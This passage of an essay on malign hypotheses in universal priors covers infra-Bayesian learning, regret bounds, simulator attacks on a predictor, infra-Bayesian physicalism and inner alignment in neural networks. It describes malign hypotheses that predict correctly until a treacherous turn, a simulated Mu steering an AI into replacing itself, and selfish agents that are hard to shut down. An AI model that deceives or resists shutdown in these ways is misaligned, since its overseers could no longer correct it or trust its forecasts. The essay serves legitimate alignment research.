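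When none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian learner may still find a good approximation, or its beliefs may never settle. The essay's example is a learner who believes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. It keeps favouring heads for the first 11 of these, and by the end of the run it favours tails, just before 64 heads.

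This matters for malign hypotheses because the threshold vote and the pessimistic imitator both rely on the true hypothesis to contradict false predictions. Without it, δ is zero and the vote's limit of about 2ε/δ queries is infinite. The vote eliminates any hypothesis after one error, so it would eventually eliminate every benign approximation of the true one, however close. If a malign hypothesis outlasted them all, no remaining hypothesis would contradict its false predictions.

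### Sets of distributions

In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a closed convex set of probability distributions, also called a credal set. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. The idea comes from an older field called imprecise probability. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces it with a well-known puzzle about two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red explains this, because the values of a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black would then add up to $100.

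A credal set does explain it. Suppose the chance of red in the second urn is between 40 and 60 per cent. In the worst case, a bet on red has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and so does a bet on black, so each bet is worth $40. Requiring the set to be convex never changes the worst case, because the expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under its parts.

An infra-Bayesian agent has many such hypotheses, each with a prior weight. To value a plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any distribution in a hypothesis gives the plan, does this for every hypothesis, and averages the results by weight:

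value of plan = sum over hypotheses of (weight × worst-case expected reward within the hypothesis).

The infra-Bayesian agent then picks the plan with the highest value. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also uses a worst case, but over all the world-models that still look plausible. An infra-Bayesian agent is pessimistic only about what each hypothesis leaves open. Under some hypotheses, a meteor may kill everyone whatever the agent does. Such a hypothesis lowers the value of all plans equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

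The essay on Bayesianism gives an example where the rule helps. A powerful predictor chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each with an even chance of "yes". Bob, a Bayesian, may bet on the answer or decline. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He believes his bet can't affect the truth, so he values it at 5 cents and accepts. But the predictor foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. He would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that fixes the chance of each answer but leaves open how the predictor chooses. For any answers she might plan to give, the hypothesis allows a predictor that asks a question she would get wrong whenever it can, so she declines.

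Kosoy treats predictors in general the same way. The hypothesis lets the predictor guess anything, but assigns infinite reward to a wrong guess. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it plans as though every guess will be right.

### Even bits and odd bits

Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits. Let Half be the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0. Half is the set of all distributions that assign probability one to this. In some of these distributions the odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips, in others they copy the binary digits of pi, and in others they form an uncomputable sequence.

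Suppose an agent that believes Half can place bets that cost 50 cents and pay $1 if they win. A bet that bit 2 is 0 wins under every distribution in the set, so the agent values it at a profit of 50 cents. It values a bet that bit 3 is 0 at a loss of 50 cents, because the set includes distributions in which bit 3 is certainly 1. It assigns the same loss to a bet that bit 3 is 1, because the set also includes distributions in which bit 3 is certainly 0. The agent takes the first bet and declines the other two.

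A Bayesian must assign bit 3 a probability, and will bet if that probability favors either value even slightly. If a process in the world computes the Bayesian's forecast and sets each odd bit to the value with the lower forecast probability, the Bayesian loses 50 cents every time. That process takes more computation than the Bayesian has, so none of the Bayesian's hypotheses describes it, but Half is still true of this world.

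Learning works much as it does for a Bayesian. Suppose the agent splits its weight equally between Half and a rival hypothesis on which every even bit is 1 and the odd bits are again left open. At first, a bet that bit 2 is 0 is worth nothing on balance. Once bit 2 is observed to be 0, the rival is ruled out, and every later bet that an even bit is 0 is worth the full 50 cents. The agent has learned the rule for the even bits, but it has learned nothing about the odd bits because both hypotheses allowed them to take any values.

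The agent can profit from a pattern in the odd bits only if one of its hypotheses describes that pattern. Suppose it puts 99 per cent on Half and 1 per cent on All, the hypothesis that every bit is 0. A single bet that bit 1 is 0 has a value of −49 cents. But the agent can plan to bet on 0 at each odd bit and stop after the first loss. With N odd bits to come, the plan earns 50N cents under All, and its worst case under Half is losing 50 cents on the first bet. Its value is 0.5N − 49.5 cents, so the agent tries it when at least 100 odd bits remain.

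### Updating without changing plans

In these examples, the agent either chooses a whole plan before any data arrive or rules out a hypothesis completely. An agent that updates as it goes, by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set, can reject its own earlier plan.

Suppose a lamp turns red or green. If it turns green, the agent earns 80 points and has nothing to decide. If it turns red, the agent chooses between a safe action, which earns 50 points, and a risky one. The hypothesis contains two distributions, P and Q, and their mixtures. Under P the lamp is red half the time and the risky action earns 100 points. Under Q the lamp is red a tenth of the time and the risky action earns nothing.

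| Plan if the lamp is red | Expected points under P | Expected points under Q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| Safe action | 65 | 77 | 65 |

Before the lamp turns on, the agent prefers the risky plan. Suppose the lamp then turns red, and the agent updates P and Q separately. The risky action now earns 100 points under P and none under Q, so its worst case is 0. The safe action earns 50 under both, so the agent switches to it. Updating separately ignores the fact that, under Q, a red lamp was unlikely and the agent would earn 80 points nearly all the time.

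The remedy is to attach two numbers to each distribution. One is a scale, which records how probable the distribution made the observations so far. The other is an offset, which records the reward the agent expected from branches that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update for an observation L as

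(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μ is the distribution, λ the scale, b the offset and g the reward. The term μL keeps only the part of μ that agrees with the observation, and the last term adds the expected reward from the part that doesn't. After a red lamp, P has scale 0.5 and offset 40, and Q has scale 0.1 and offset 72. The risky action is worth 0.5 × 100 + 40 = 90 under P and 72 under Q, as in the table, and the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the whole set without changing how the plans rank. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

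The offset depends on rewards, so two agents with the same prior and data but different rewards can hold different sets after an update. This complicates any safety design that compares posterior weights, because an ordinary Bayesian learner's weights depend only on its prior and data.

### What the regret theorems guarantee

Regret is the reward a learner loses because it doesn't know the truth at the start. Kosoy's 2024 thesis bounds it for bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly picks from the same set of actions. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. Every round, an adversary may choose any distribution in the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the agent's action, and may take everything that has happened so far into account. The regret over N rounds is

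N × (the best worst-case reward of any action under the true hypothesis) − (the agent's expected total reward).

The benchmark is what someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, which may be much less than the best result available in hindsight.

One of the thesis's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day while residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown. The hypothesis doesn't specify the split between destinations, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. Kosoy proves that for problems with this kind of linear structure, regret over N days grows no faster than about the square root of N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per day shrinks towards zero.

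Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to a much wider class of problems. Several hypotheses can be true at once in their setting, since a vague one and a detailed one may both fit the world. An agent with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis promises, or better. Their main theorem bounds the regret over T rounds by

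2T × D(√(B/T)) + A + 2Tf.

B limits the total error of the agent's forecasts, A limits how far they overestimate its reward, and f is the permitted probability of failure. D(x) is the shortfall that the agent can't avoid against hypotheses within about x of its current estimate. If D(x) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of x, and the forecasting errors grow slowly enough, regret grows more slowly than T. If D(x) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of x, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

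Their forecaster for a finite list of hypotheses works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stay outside the set that the hypothesis allows. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the forecasts must move towards the set that the true hypothesis allows. For n hypotheses, the total inaccuracy is at most ln(2n/f). With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses and f = 1 per cent, this bound is about 698, compared with 693 for the ordinary mixture when the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to specify.

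The forecasts can satisfy a true hypothesis and still be wrong. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a true hypothesis implies that an action earns at least 0.7, the action actually earns 0.8, and the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast stays within the range the hypothesis allows, so the hypothesis's bettor cannot profit. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever forecasts of reward are too high.

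They also apply the theorem to problems where the situation changes during an episode and each episode starts afresh. For H steps per episode, S situations and A actions, regret over T episodes grows like H × √(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 steps, 10 situations and 4 actions, this falls below the largest possible loss only after about 400,000 episodes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for linear bandits where the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. Its regret is also about √T, but they show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so those almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

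Hypotheses that leave some outcomes open can also slow learning. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that list which outcomes are possible, without probabilities. The learner must predict a set of outcomes that includes the actual one and excludes everything the true hypothesis forbids. In the bits example, the right prediction is "0" for an even-numbered bit and "0 or 1" for an odd-numbered one. Depending on which hypotheses the learner considers, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds stays constant, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N.

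Even with a finite list of hypotheses, a learner can make many mistakes. Suppose there are n switches, and each hypothesis is that one particular switch always gives 1 while the others may give anything. These hypotheses are hard to refute because they forbid very little, and Kosoy shows that an adversary can force n − 1 mistakes. For a million switches that is 999,999 mistakes, whereas a million ordinary hypotheses, which predict a single outcome each time, would allow at most about 20.

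Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems in which the situation doesn't change. In an environment that its hypothesis only partly specified, the agent had lower worst-case regret than the classical agents they compared it with. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, smaller prize.

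All the regret theorems still require at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. If even one even-numbered bit is 1, Half is false, and the agent has no guarantee unless another of its hypotheses is true. This requirement is a weaker form of realizability, because a short, partial description of the world is enough.

### Traps

None of these bounds covers irreversible mistakes, because a bandit offers the same actions every round and Appel and Kosoy's episodes restart. Kosoy's thesis leaves environments with a lasting state to future work.

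The Heaven or Hell example shows why the theory can't simply be extended to environments where a mistake can be permanent. In this example, Hell gives zero reward, and two hypotheses disagree about which action leads there. Whatever the agent does first, it has at least an even chance of ending up in Hell under one of the hypotheses, so its regret under that hypothesis grows in proportion to the time horizon T. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses include ordinary ones as a special case, so the same limit applies to infra-Bayesian learners.

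Merging the two hypotheses into a single vaguer one, under which either action may lead to Hell, reduces the regret to zero, but only by lowering the benchmark. The best guaranteed reward is then also zero, so even an agent that ends up in Hell meets the benchmark.

### What this does for malign hypotheses

The regret theorems apply to every list of hypotheses of the right form, including lists that contain malign ones. But like Hutter's bounds for the ordinary mixture, they limit only total losses. Regret of √T over a million rounds allows the agent to suffer the maximum loss in 1,000 of them, and agents inside a hypothesis could choose which ones.

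Part of the original problem remains in the bits example. Suppose Half is true, and All is a malign hypothesis whose agents have predicted every odd bit correctly so far. They then predict 0 for an odd bit that will be 1. The infra-Bayesian agent can place a bet that wins 50 cents if the bit is 0 and loses a large sum if it is 1. Half counts against the bet because it allows the bit to be 1. But if All started with 2²⁰ times the weight of Half, the agent will accept unless it could lose more than about $524,000. An exactly true hypothesis with the same weight as Half would have given the same protection. So the ratio of malign weight to true weight matters as much here as it does for the threshold vote.

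A partially true hypothesis may be easier to find. If a world's odd bits are complicated, a hypothesis about only the even bits has a far shorter description than one covering the whole world, so it starts with more weight. But malign hypotheses can also be partial, and their agents need to predict only the features that matter to the decision they want to influence. Nobody has shown whether allowing partial hypotheses helps the true ones or the malign ones more.

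Kosoy has proposed combining infra-Bayesian learning with confidence thresholds, so that a predictor could ask for help without needing an exact model of the world. Christiano doubted in 2021 that this would work, and there still seems to be no theorem that combines the two. Appel and Kosoy's paper does not mention malign hypotheses, and the learners in the regret theorems have nobody to ask for help.

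Half also shows where a simple combination fails. At an odd bit, Half allows both 0 and 1, while the malign hypothesis All predicts 0. If the threshold vote excludes hypotheses that leave the answer open, 1 has no support, so the predictor outputs 0 without a query. If the vote counts Half as support for both answers, neither side leads by more than ε, so the predictor queries. But no answer about an odd bit can contradict Half, so the predictor would query at every odd bit forever, even after All was eliminated. Kosoy's limit on queries doesn't apply here, because it depends on each query eliminating at least one hypothesis.

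Such a predictor could answer "0 or 1" at odd bits and leave the user to decline any bet on them. This is safe only where declining is safe, a condition that Plaut's agent without a mentor also needs. Where declining is unsafe, someone would have to show that whatever the true hypothesis leaves open is harmless even if a malign hypothesis decides it.

Kosoy also hopes that infra-Bayesian physicalism will help. It uses these partial hypotheses to describe a world without singling out the predictor's own input, which removes the bridge rules that give simulators their advantage.

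## Changing the prior so that simulators lose their advantage

The prior determines how far malign hypotheses outweigh the true one, so a better prior could make Kosoy's threshold vote practical. BoMAI's penalty on memory was one attempt to adjust the prior. Kosoy's attempts concern the bridge rule, which locates the predictor's own input in the modelled world.

### The cost of finding the predictor

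Consider a predictor whose input is the picture from a camera on a laboratory roof. The laws of physics describe fields and particles and don't refer to the camera, so a hypothesis that forecasts the next picture also needs a bridge rule, which states where and when the picture is taken and how to turn the particles there into pixel values. If every cubic metre of the observable universe has its own number, specifying one takes about 268 bits. Specifying one second since the Big Bang takes about another 59, and the rule for turning particles into pixels adds more. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think that the whole bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

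Simulators can avoid much of this penalty. Kosoy and Appel imagine Kappa, a powerful AI in our universe, and Mu, a superintelligent agent in a hypothetical one. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and records what Kappa would observe. Kosoy told the interviewer Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that Mu would write the record into something easy to describe in the basic physics of Mu's universe, such as its equivalent of electron spins. A program that simulates Mu's universe then needs only a short rule to read the record.

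Mu also chooses whom to simulate. If our universe contains a billion predictors worth attacking, 30 bits are enough to pick out one of them, compared with about 327 for naming an arbitrary place and time. This exaggerates the saving because an honest program can also use a shorter pointer, such as a description of what a predictor looks like. For that reason, Wyeth thought the gap couldn't be large. Kosoy suggested to Filan that simulators might save a hundred bits.

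Once Kappa is convinced that it is in Mu's simulation, Mu controls Kappa's forecasts. In Kosoy's example, Mu makes Kappa expect something horrible unless it replaces itself with a different AI, and something wonderful if it does. Kappa makes the replacement and nothing wonderful happens, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then Kappa has already been replaced. Filan described a version in which Mu threatens disaster if Kappa ever departs from a certain policy. Kappa never departs from it, so it never sees the hypothesis refuted.

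The few hundred bits needed to specify the bridge rule cause a Solomonoff predictor only a limited number of early mistakes, after which it predicts well. Kosoy and Appel argue that these bits may hurt practical learners far more. In a game that rewards only the correct n-digit password, for example, learning time grows like 2ⁿ. They add that if an accurate malign hypothesis has a lead of 500 bits, a cautious predictor has to keep considering hypotheses that are 2⁵⁰⁰ times less likely than its favourite.

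Describing the world from the predictor's own position distorts its beliefs even without simulators. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera and all the pixels go black. That event is very short to describe in terms of the input, so the hypothesis that a physical constant doubles when it happens is barely longer than ordinary physics. Describing the same event in terms of particles would take a great many bits, and no physicist would take the hypothesis seriously. The twins that get around a KL penalty have short descriptions for the same reason.

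### A random machine for the bridge rule

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a prior that treats physics and the bridge rule differently. It uses finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states that read symbols one at a time and look up in a table which state to enter next. To draw a hypothesis from this prior:

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior. This represents the physics.
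2. Draw a number of states, n, from a simple distribution with a very large average, such as one proportional to 1/n^(1+a) for some small a. If a is 0.01, n exceeds a million about 87 per cent of the time.
3. Fill in the table of an n-state automaton at random.
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton, which represents the bridge rule.

Kosoy expects the laws of physics to be short to write down but possibly very slow to compute, and a bridge rule to be quick to compute but possibly long. The Solomonoff prior penalizes the length of both, so simulators gain by shortening the bridge rule. In the two-part prior, she argued, the bridge rule gets the same large budget however simple it is, so simulators gain nothing by simplifying it. She acknowledged that the two-part prior is still a kind of simplicity prior and differs from the Solomonoff prior only by a constant factor, but the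 simulators' advantage is also only a constant factor.

Christiano had once considered a very similar idea but ran into trouble with giant universes. A short program can run every possible program by taking one step of the first, then a step each of the first and second, and so on. Its output contains the output of every program. If the prior doesn't penalize complexity in the bridge rule, the rule can then pick out any program, however long. The prior would no longer favour simple hypotheses, and it would penalize malign programs no more than any others.

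Kosoy replied that complexity in the bridge rule isn't free, because the rule doesn't come from a simplicity prior. Suppose that picking out a program of n bits takes an automaton with n particular states, hidden somewhere in a random automaton with m states. There are m!/(m − n)! ways to choose which states play which part. Each chosen state has two entries in the table (one for reading 0 and one for reading 1), and each entry is right with probability 1/m. The chance that the random automaton contains the required one is therefore roughly

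m!/(m − n)! × m^(−2n) ≈ m^(−n).

For a program of 100 bits and an automaton with a million states, this is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which corresponds to about 2,000 bits. Writing the program directly takes only 100 bits, so the giant universe is a very inefficient way to describe anything.

This answers Christiano's objection, but the same formula seems to count against the honest bridge rule. With a million states, each particular state a rule needs adds a penalty of about 20 bits. If the rule for reading a camera in our universe needs 1,000 particular states and the simulators' rule needs 10, the penalties are about 20,000 bits and 200 bits. The honest hypothesis could move its bridge rule into the physics program, but the rule would then be penalized for length as before. So the simulators would keep their lead unless a great many different automata read our world equally well. Kosoy's sketch has no calculation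 for the honest rule. She thought it should be possible to prove that two agents who use this prior in the same universe, with roughly the same information, reach similar conclusions as a tends to zero.

### Leaving simulators out of the prior

Kosoy has also considered an "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start. Its designers would first have to work out which simulators are likely and what they would want, a subject known as metacosmology. She doubted this could be done in practice.

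No general procedure can decide whether the universe inside a program will ever contain agents who interfere with predictions. A simple ban on hypotheses with simulators in them would also remove the true hypothesis, because any accurate model of our world contains intelligent beings who run simulations. That would make δ zero, and none of the earlier guarantees would hold.

Studying metacosmology could also help the attackers if the predictor had access to the research. Kosoy and Appel point out that Mu can influence Kappa only if Kappa can predict Mu's motives in some detail, which requires a good understanding of the subject. A predictor that knew too little about metacosmology to guess what simulators wanted would be harder to manipulate in this way.

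### A universe described from outside

Kosoy's most developed answer is to remove the bridge rule. Standard theories of ideal agents separate the agent from its environment and connect the two only through observations and actions, so their hypotheses have to describe the world as it appears to the agent. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2021, a hypothesis describes the universe from outside, as a physicist would. The agent knows its own program and searches the universe for places where that program is running. The inputs to those runs are observations the agent might have.

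This requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. To find out whether the universe runs a particular program that outputs 0 or 1, Kosoy and Appel compare how the universe would look if the output were 0 with how it would look if the output were 1. If it would look the same either way, nothing in it depends on the output, and there is no reason to think it runs the program. If it could never look the same in both cases, it certainly runs the program.

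Between these extremes, the answer is a probability. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program's output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if it is 1. The two cases overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the universe doesn't run the program is at most their sum, 0.4. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform.

An agent can apply the same test to itself. In Kosoy's example for Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that its program, given a red room as input, would lift the left hand, and then that it would lift the right. If the universe the hypothesis describes would differ between the two cases, that universe is running the agent's program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

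The theory needs infra-Bayesian hypotheses because an ordinary probability distribution doesn't allow for a program's output being different from what it is. Under the bridge transform, an ordinary distribution also implies that more or less every program is always running. The agent must be uncertain in the infra-Bayesian sense about the outputs of programs, including its own future choices.

This means that a physicalist Kappa's honest hypothesis has to describe our universe but doesn't have to say where the camera is. Kappa finds where its program runs by a calculation that is the same for every hypothesis and adds nothing to the length of any of them. Mu can still write the record into electron spins, but a short rule for reading them no longer helps. Mu also gains nothing by running many copies of Kappa, because the theory does not distinguish one copy of a program from many running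 on the same input. Kosoy defends this by asking whether a computer with thicker wires, or one that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, would count as two copies.

Simulators might also start Kappa's program in the middle of an invented history. Kosoy and Appel restrict the agent's decisions to inputs with a real past, meaning that the universe also ran the program at every earlier step of the history. Without this restriction, the agent could never trust its memory and so could never learn. The restriction excludes a simulator who invents Kappa's memories, but not one who runs Kappa through its whole history.

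The hypothesis containing Mu could still win if Mu's laws of physics had a shorter description than ours. Christiano's original argument relies partly on this, since its simulators live in a universe chosen for its simplicity. A physicalist agent would seem to have the same reason to favour such a universe as any other user of a simplicity prior, provided that the universe runs the agent's program on the right inputs. Kosoy doubts that a malign hypothesis would explain anything extra about our laws. This doubt applies to hypotheses that add simulators to our physics, but it is less clear that it applies to simulators with a simpler physics of their own.

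### The price of physicalism

Removing the bridge rule from an agent's beliefs isn't enough if its goals contain one. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the number of paperclips. The laws of physics aren't written in terms of paperclips, so somebody has to write a rule for finding them among the particles, and this rule has the same weakness as a bridge rule. Simulators could arrange the particles of their own universe so that a short rule finds what appear to be paperclips there.

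Kosoy and Appel avoid this by having the agent care only about which programs are running and what they output. A physicalist who wants paperclips wants the universe to run the computation that corresponds to a physical world full of paperclips. Such an agent values a simulated paperclip as much as any other. Kosoy told Filan that some people may object to this consequence and others may find it liberating.

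The most serious drawback that Kosoy and Appel identified is the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent can like some programs more than others but can never prefer that fewer run. This is because the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Any description of the universe might leave out finer detail, perhaps something beneath the quantum fields, and the program could be running there. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it disliked a program, it would plan as if the program were running somewhere whatever the agent did, and the dislike could never affect a decision.

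Kosoy gave an example in the comments on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Suppose an agent cares only about its own experiences, and the only two it can have are seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It must consider having neither experience the worst outcome and having both the best. More generally, a selfish physicalist must regard death as the worst outcome and can never object to the creation of another copy of itself. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. An agent that cares about others must rank the destruction of everything it values as the worst outcome, although people can easily imagine lives that are worse than not existing.

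Of the several responses Kosoy and Appel listed, they thought the most plausible was that people aren't perfect physicalists, so the theory of human preferences needs something more. They also suggested that an agent can never be sure that death is the end, and might rank death above the worst case because of the chance of an afterlife. A third option was to accept the odd consequences. A year later Kosoy called the problem the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

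They also considered a fix that keeps only the possibilities in which as few computations as possible are running, but in 2021 they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 post by Marcus Ogren, who credits Kosoy with the mathematics, develops a version of this fix called the conservative bridge transform. With this transform, a hypothesis can imply that a program isn't running, so an agent can want it not to run.

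Learning more should only rule possibilities out, but the new transform, unlike the old one, doesn't guarantee this. Ogren gives a counterexample with a single computation that has two possible results, and a physical universe with only one possible state. If the agent starts out knowing nothing about either, the conservative transform makes it certain that the computation isn't running. If it then adopts a narrower hypothesis, in which the result is 1, the transform makes it conclude that the computation is running, a possibility the vaguer hypothesis had ruled out. Ogren describes the first conclusion as a confident statement that computations and physics have no connection at all, when the agent had no information either way.

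### What Kosoy and Appel proved

The 2021 theorems show that the bridge transform always exists, that applying it twice adds nothing, and that making a hypothesis more precise makes the result more precise. The theorems cover only finite sets of physical states and programs and a finite number of time steps.

Kosoy and Appel also checked the theory against the usual setting, in which an agent is separate from its environment. The physicalist calculation gives every policy the same expected loss as the ordinary infra-Bayesian one under certain conditions, including that nothing in the environment simulates the agent on histories that don't actually happen. The theory therefore includes the ordinary one as a special case, but this result doesn't cover the situations in which simulators matter.

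None of the theorems bounds the loss of a physicalist agent or deals with malign hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that simple bounds should be within reach. For example, if the agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in and causes it no loss, it should lose no more than an agent that knew from the start. In 2025 Ogren still called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory, and listed a suitable definition of regret as future work.

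The result that would bear most directly on simulators is also a conjecture. Kosoy hopes to extend a theorem by Robert Aumann, which says that people who start with the same prior and know each other's opinions can't go on disagreeing. She regards a malign prior as a case of disagreement, in which a machine and its users see much the same evidence but only the machine concludes that it is in a simulation. The theorem doesn't rule this out for ordinary agents, because each has a prior defined from its own position, and these priors differ. Physicalist agents in the same universe could share a prior, and Kosoy conjectures that they would then have to agree.

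Sharing a prior with the machine would protect the users only if that prior were reasonable. If it favoured simulators with very simple laws, the machine and its users would both believe in them. A physicalist predictor would also still need a way to ask for help. Because its hypotheses are infra-Bayesian, a vote among them would have the same difficulty as before with questions that the true hypothesis leaves open.

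An agent that wasn't designed as a physicalist might also become one by finding a physicalist hypothesis among those it already considers. But such a hypothesis has to refer to the agent's own program, and AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeking agent based on the Solomonoff prior, has no finite program because it can't be computed. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of its program might get around this. She thought this would reduce some of the problems, though starting as a physicalist would still have advantages.

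### Whether every flaw is an opening

Christiano worries about all these designs, which he sees as attempts to write down the right universal prior. A prior can be wrong in ways other than how it penalizes location. It also depends on a choice of programming language, and it may not account for the fact that only some places in the universe contain anyone who could be making the prediction. He wrote that unless the designers get everything right, an attacker will have a gap to exploit. He granted that they might only need to get close enough to keep ε/δ manageable, but he still found the approach frightening.

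Kosoy replied that most flaws don't help attackers, because they affect ε and δ in a similar way. Suppose the prior's programming language describes universes on a grid, such as Conway's Game of Life, in 50 fewer bits than universes like ours. Simulators on a grid would then start 50 bits ahead. But Kosoy expects simulators that evolved on a grid to have the same bias, so they would think that nearly all predictors worth influencing are on grids too. If they give universes like ours only one part in 2⁵⁰ of their attention, the hypothesis that they are simulating our predictor loses its 50-bit advantage.

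This works only if the simulators share the flaw. They don't share the one about location, because they know that some predictors matter more than others, which the Solomonoff prior doesn't account for. They might not share a bias in the programming language either. In Xu's version of the argument, the simulators look for predictors whose language gives the simulators' own universe a short description. Simulators who can work out what language a predictor uses have no reason to adopt its biases. Kosoy claimed only that most types of bias are harmless, and said that she was more optimistic than Christiano about solving such philosophical problems. She also acknowledged that much work remained, estimating that fully specifying the right infra-Bayesian prior would take us most of the way to artificial general intelligence.

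Under Christiano's alternative, which he calls epistemic competitiveness, the predictor should be able to infer whatever an agent inside one of its hypotheses could, so the designers don't have to find the flaws in advance. If that agent realizes that some decisions matter more than others, and simulates only those, the predictor should infer this too and give more weight to being in one of those situations. In the camera example, it would infer that most of the universe contains nobody whose forecasts matter. It would then need 30 bits to pick out one of the billion predictors that do matter, the same number as the simulators need.

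He considered this a reasonable first line of defence because he thought a system without it would be in trouble for other reasons anyway. But the standard is very high, because the predictor has to match the best reasoner in any hypothesis with substantial weight, and that reasoner might be a civilization that has had a billion years to think.

Nobody has turned epistemic competitiveness into an algorithm. In the same discussion, Kosoy argued that a predictor should be able to consider several plausible hypotheses, since a malign hypothesis can consider both itself and the universe it is attacking. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm. He pointed out that a malign hypothesis has an easier task, because it can think about a short list of candidates without searching a space wide enough to contain them all.

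Kosoy answered that the predictor doesn't have to find every hypothesis either, as long as it finds the true one. She wanted a kind of transitivity, where if the predictor finds one hypothesis, and that hypothesis has found a second, the predictor also finds the second. Then if the predictor found a malign hypothesis that had found the true one, it would find the true one too. She didn't know how to prove this, but thought it wasn't implausible.

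## Whether the remedies carry over to trained neural networks

Every design so far starts from a list of weighted hypotheses, even if it acts on only one of them, as BoMAI does. Gradient descent, the method used to train today's language models, uses no such list. It starts from a neural network whose parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) are random. It measures the network's error on some training data, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the error is low. The developers end up with one network, so if it contains an agent that is predicting well only for the time being, they have no second network to compare its predictions against.

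### Hubinger's objection

In 2021, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger objected that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away" by taking the imitator to be a perfect Bayesian, when nobody can guarantee that training produces one. Hubinger had coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers trained it on.

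Kosoy called this "completely unfair". She argued that perfect Bayesians have the problem too, and that solving it for them teaches us a lot. She considered the lack of a satisfactory mathematical theory of deep learning a different and broader problem. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Hubinger that the paper mostly doesn't address what makes the problem hard in practice. But he said the imitator does solve something, because Bayesian updating is itself a procedure that selects models, and it could select one containing an alien civilization that plans a treacherous turn. The imitator makes that outcome unlikely.

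Hubinger then realized that he had misread the proposal, taking the Bayesian learner to describe the trained network rather than the training process. He withdrew the comment, agreed that modelling gradient descent as Bayesian was relevant, and said he was now much more excited about the research.

He still thought most of the danger lies in how gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. He expected developers to get more from any given amount of computing power by using a local search, which only considers small changes to the current network, than by weighing a large population of hypotheses. If gradient descent prefers simple networks, then training roughly picks the MAP hypothesis, which in the earlier example is the 980-bit malign program, and there is no top set to consult. Realizability helps little here, because a true hypothesis can't contribute a conflicting prediction if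 the search never reaches it.

Kosoy didn't accept the contrast. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian updating, meaning that the amount of data it needs has a good bound relative to some rich prior. The remaining work would be to prove such a bound and add confidence thresholds. Hubinger granted that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but doubted that this would yield error bounds.

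Cohen also argued that a system with general intelligence has to generate many hypotheses, since even understanding an ambiguous remark means considering two readings. He therefore expected a capable network to compare very different models of the world internally. Hubinger thought that gradient descent, like evolution, could find an agent that does science even though the search process can't do science. These views are compatible, but Cohen's alone doesn't show that the remedies carry over, because a malign network can weigh the true hypothesis internally and still output something else. The remedies would need a way to read the alternatives out of the network, which Cohen described as the problem his theory leaves for neural networks.

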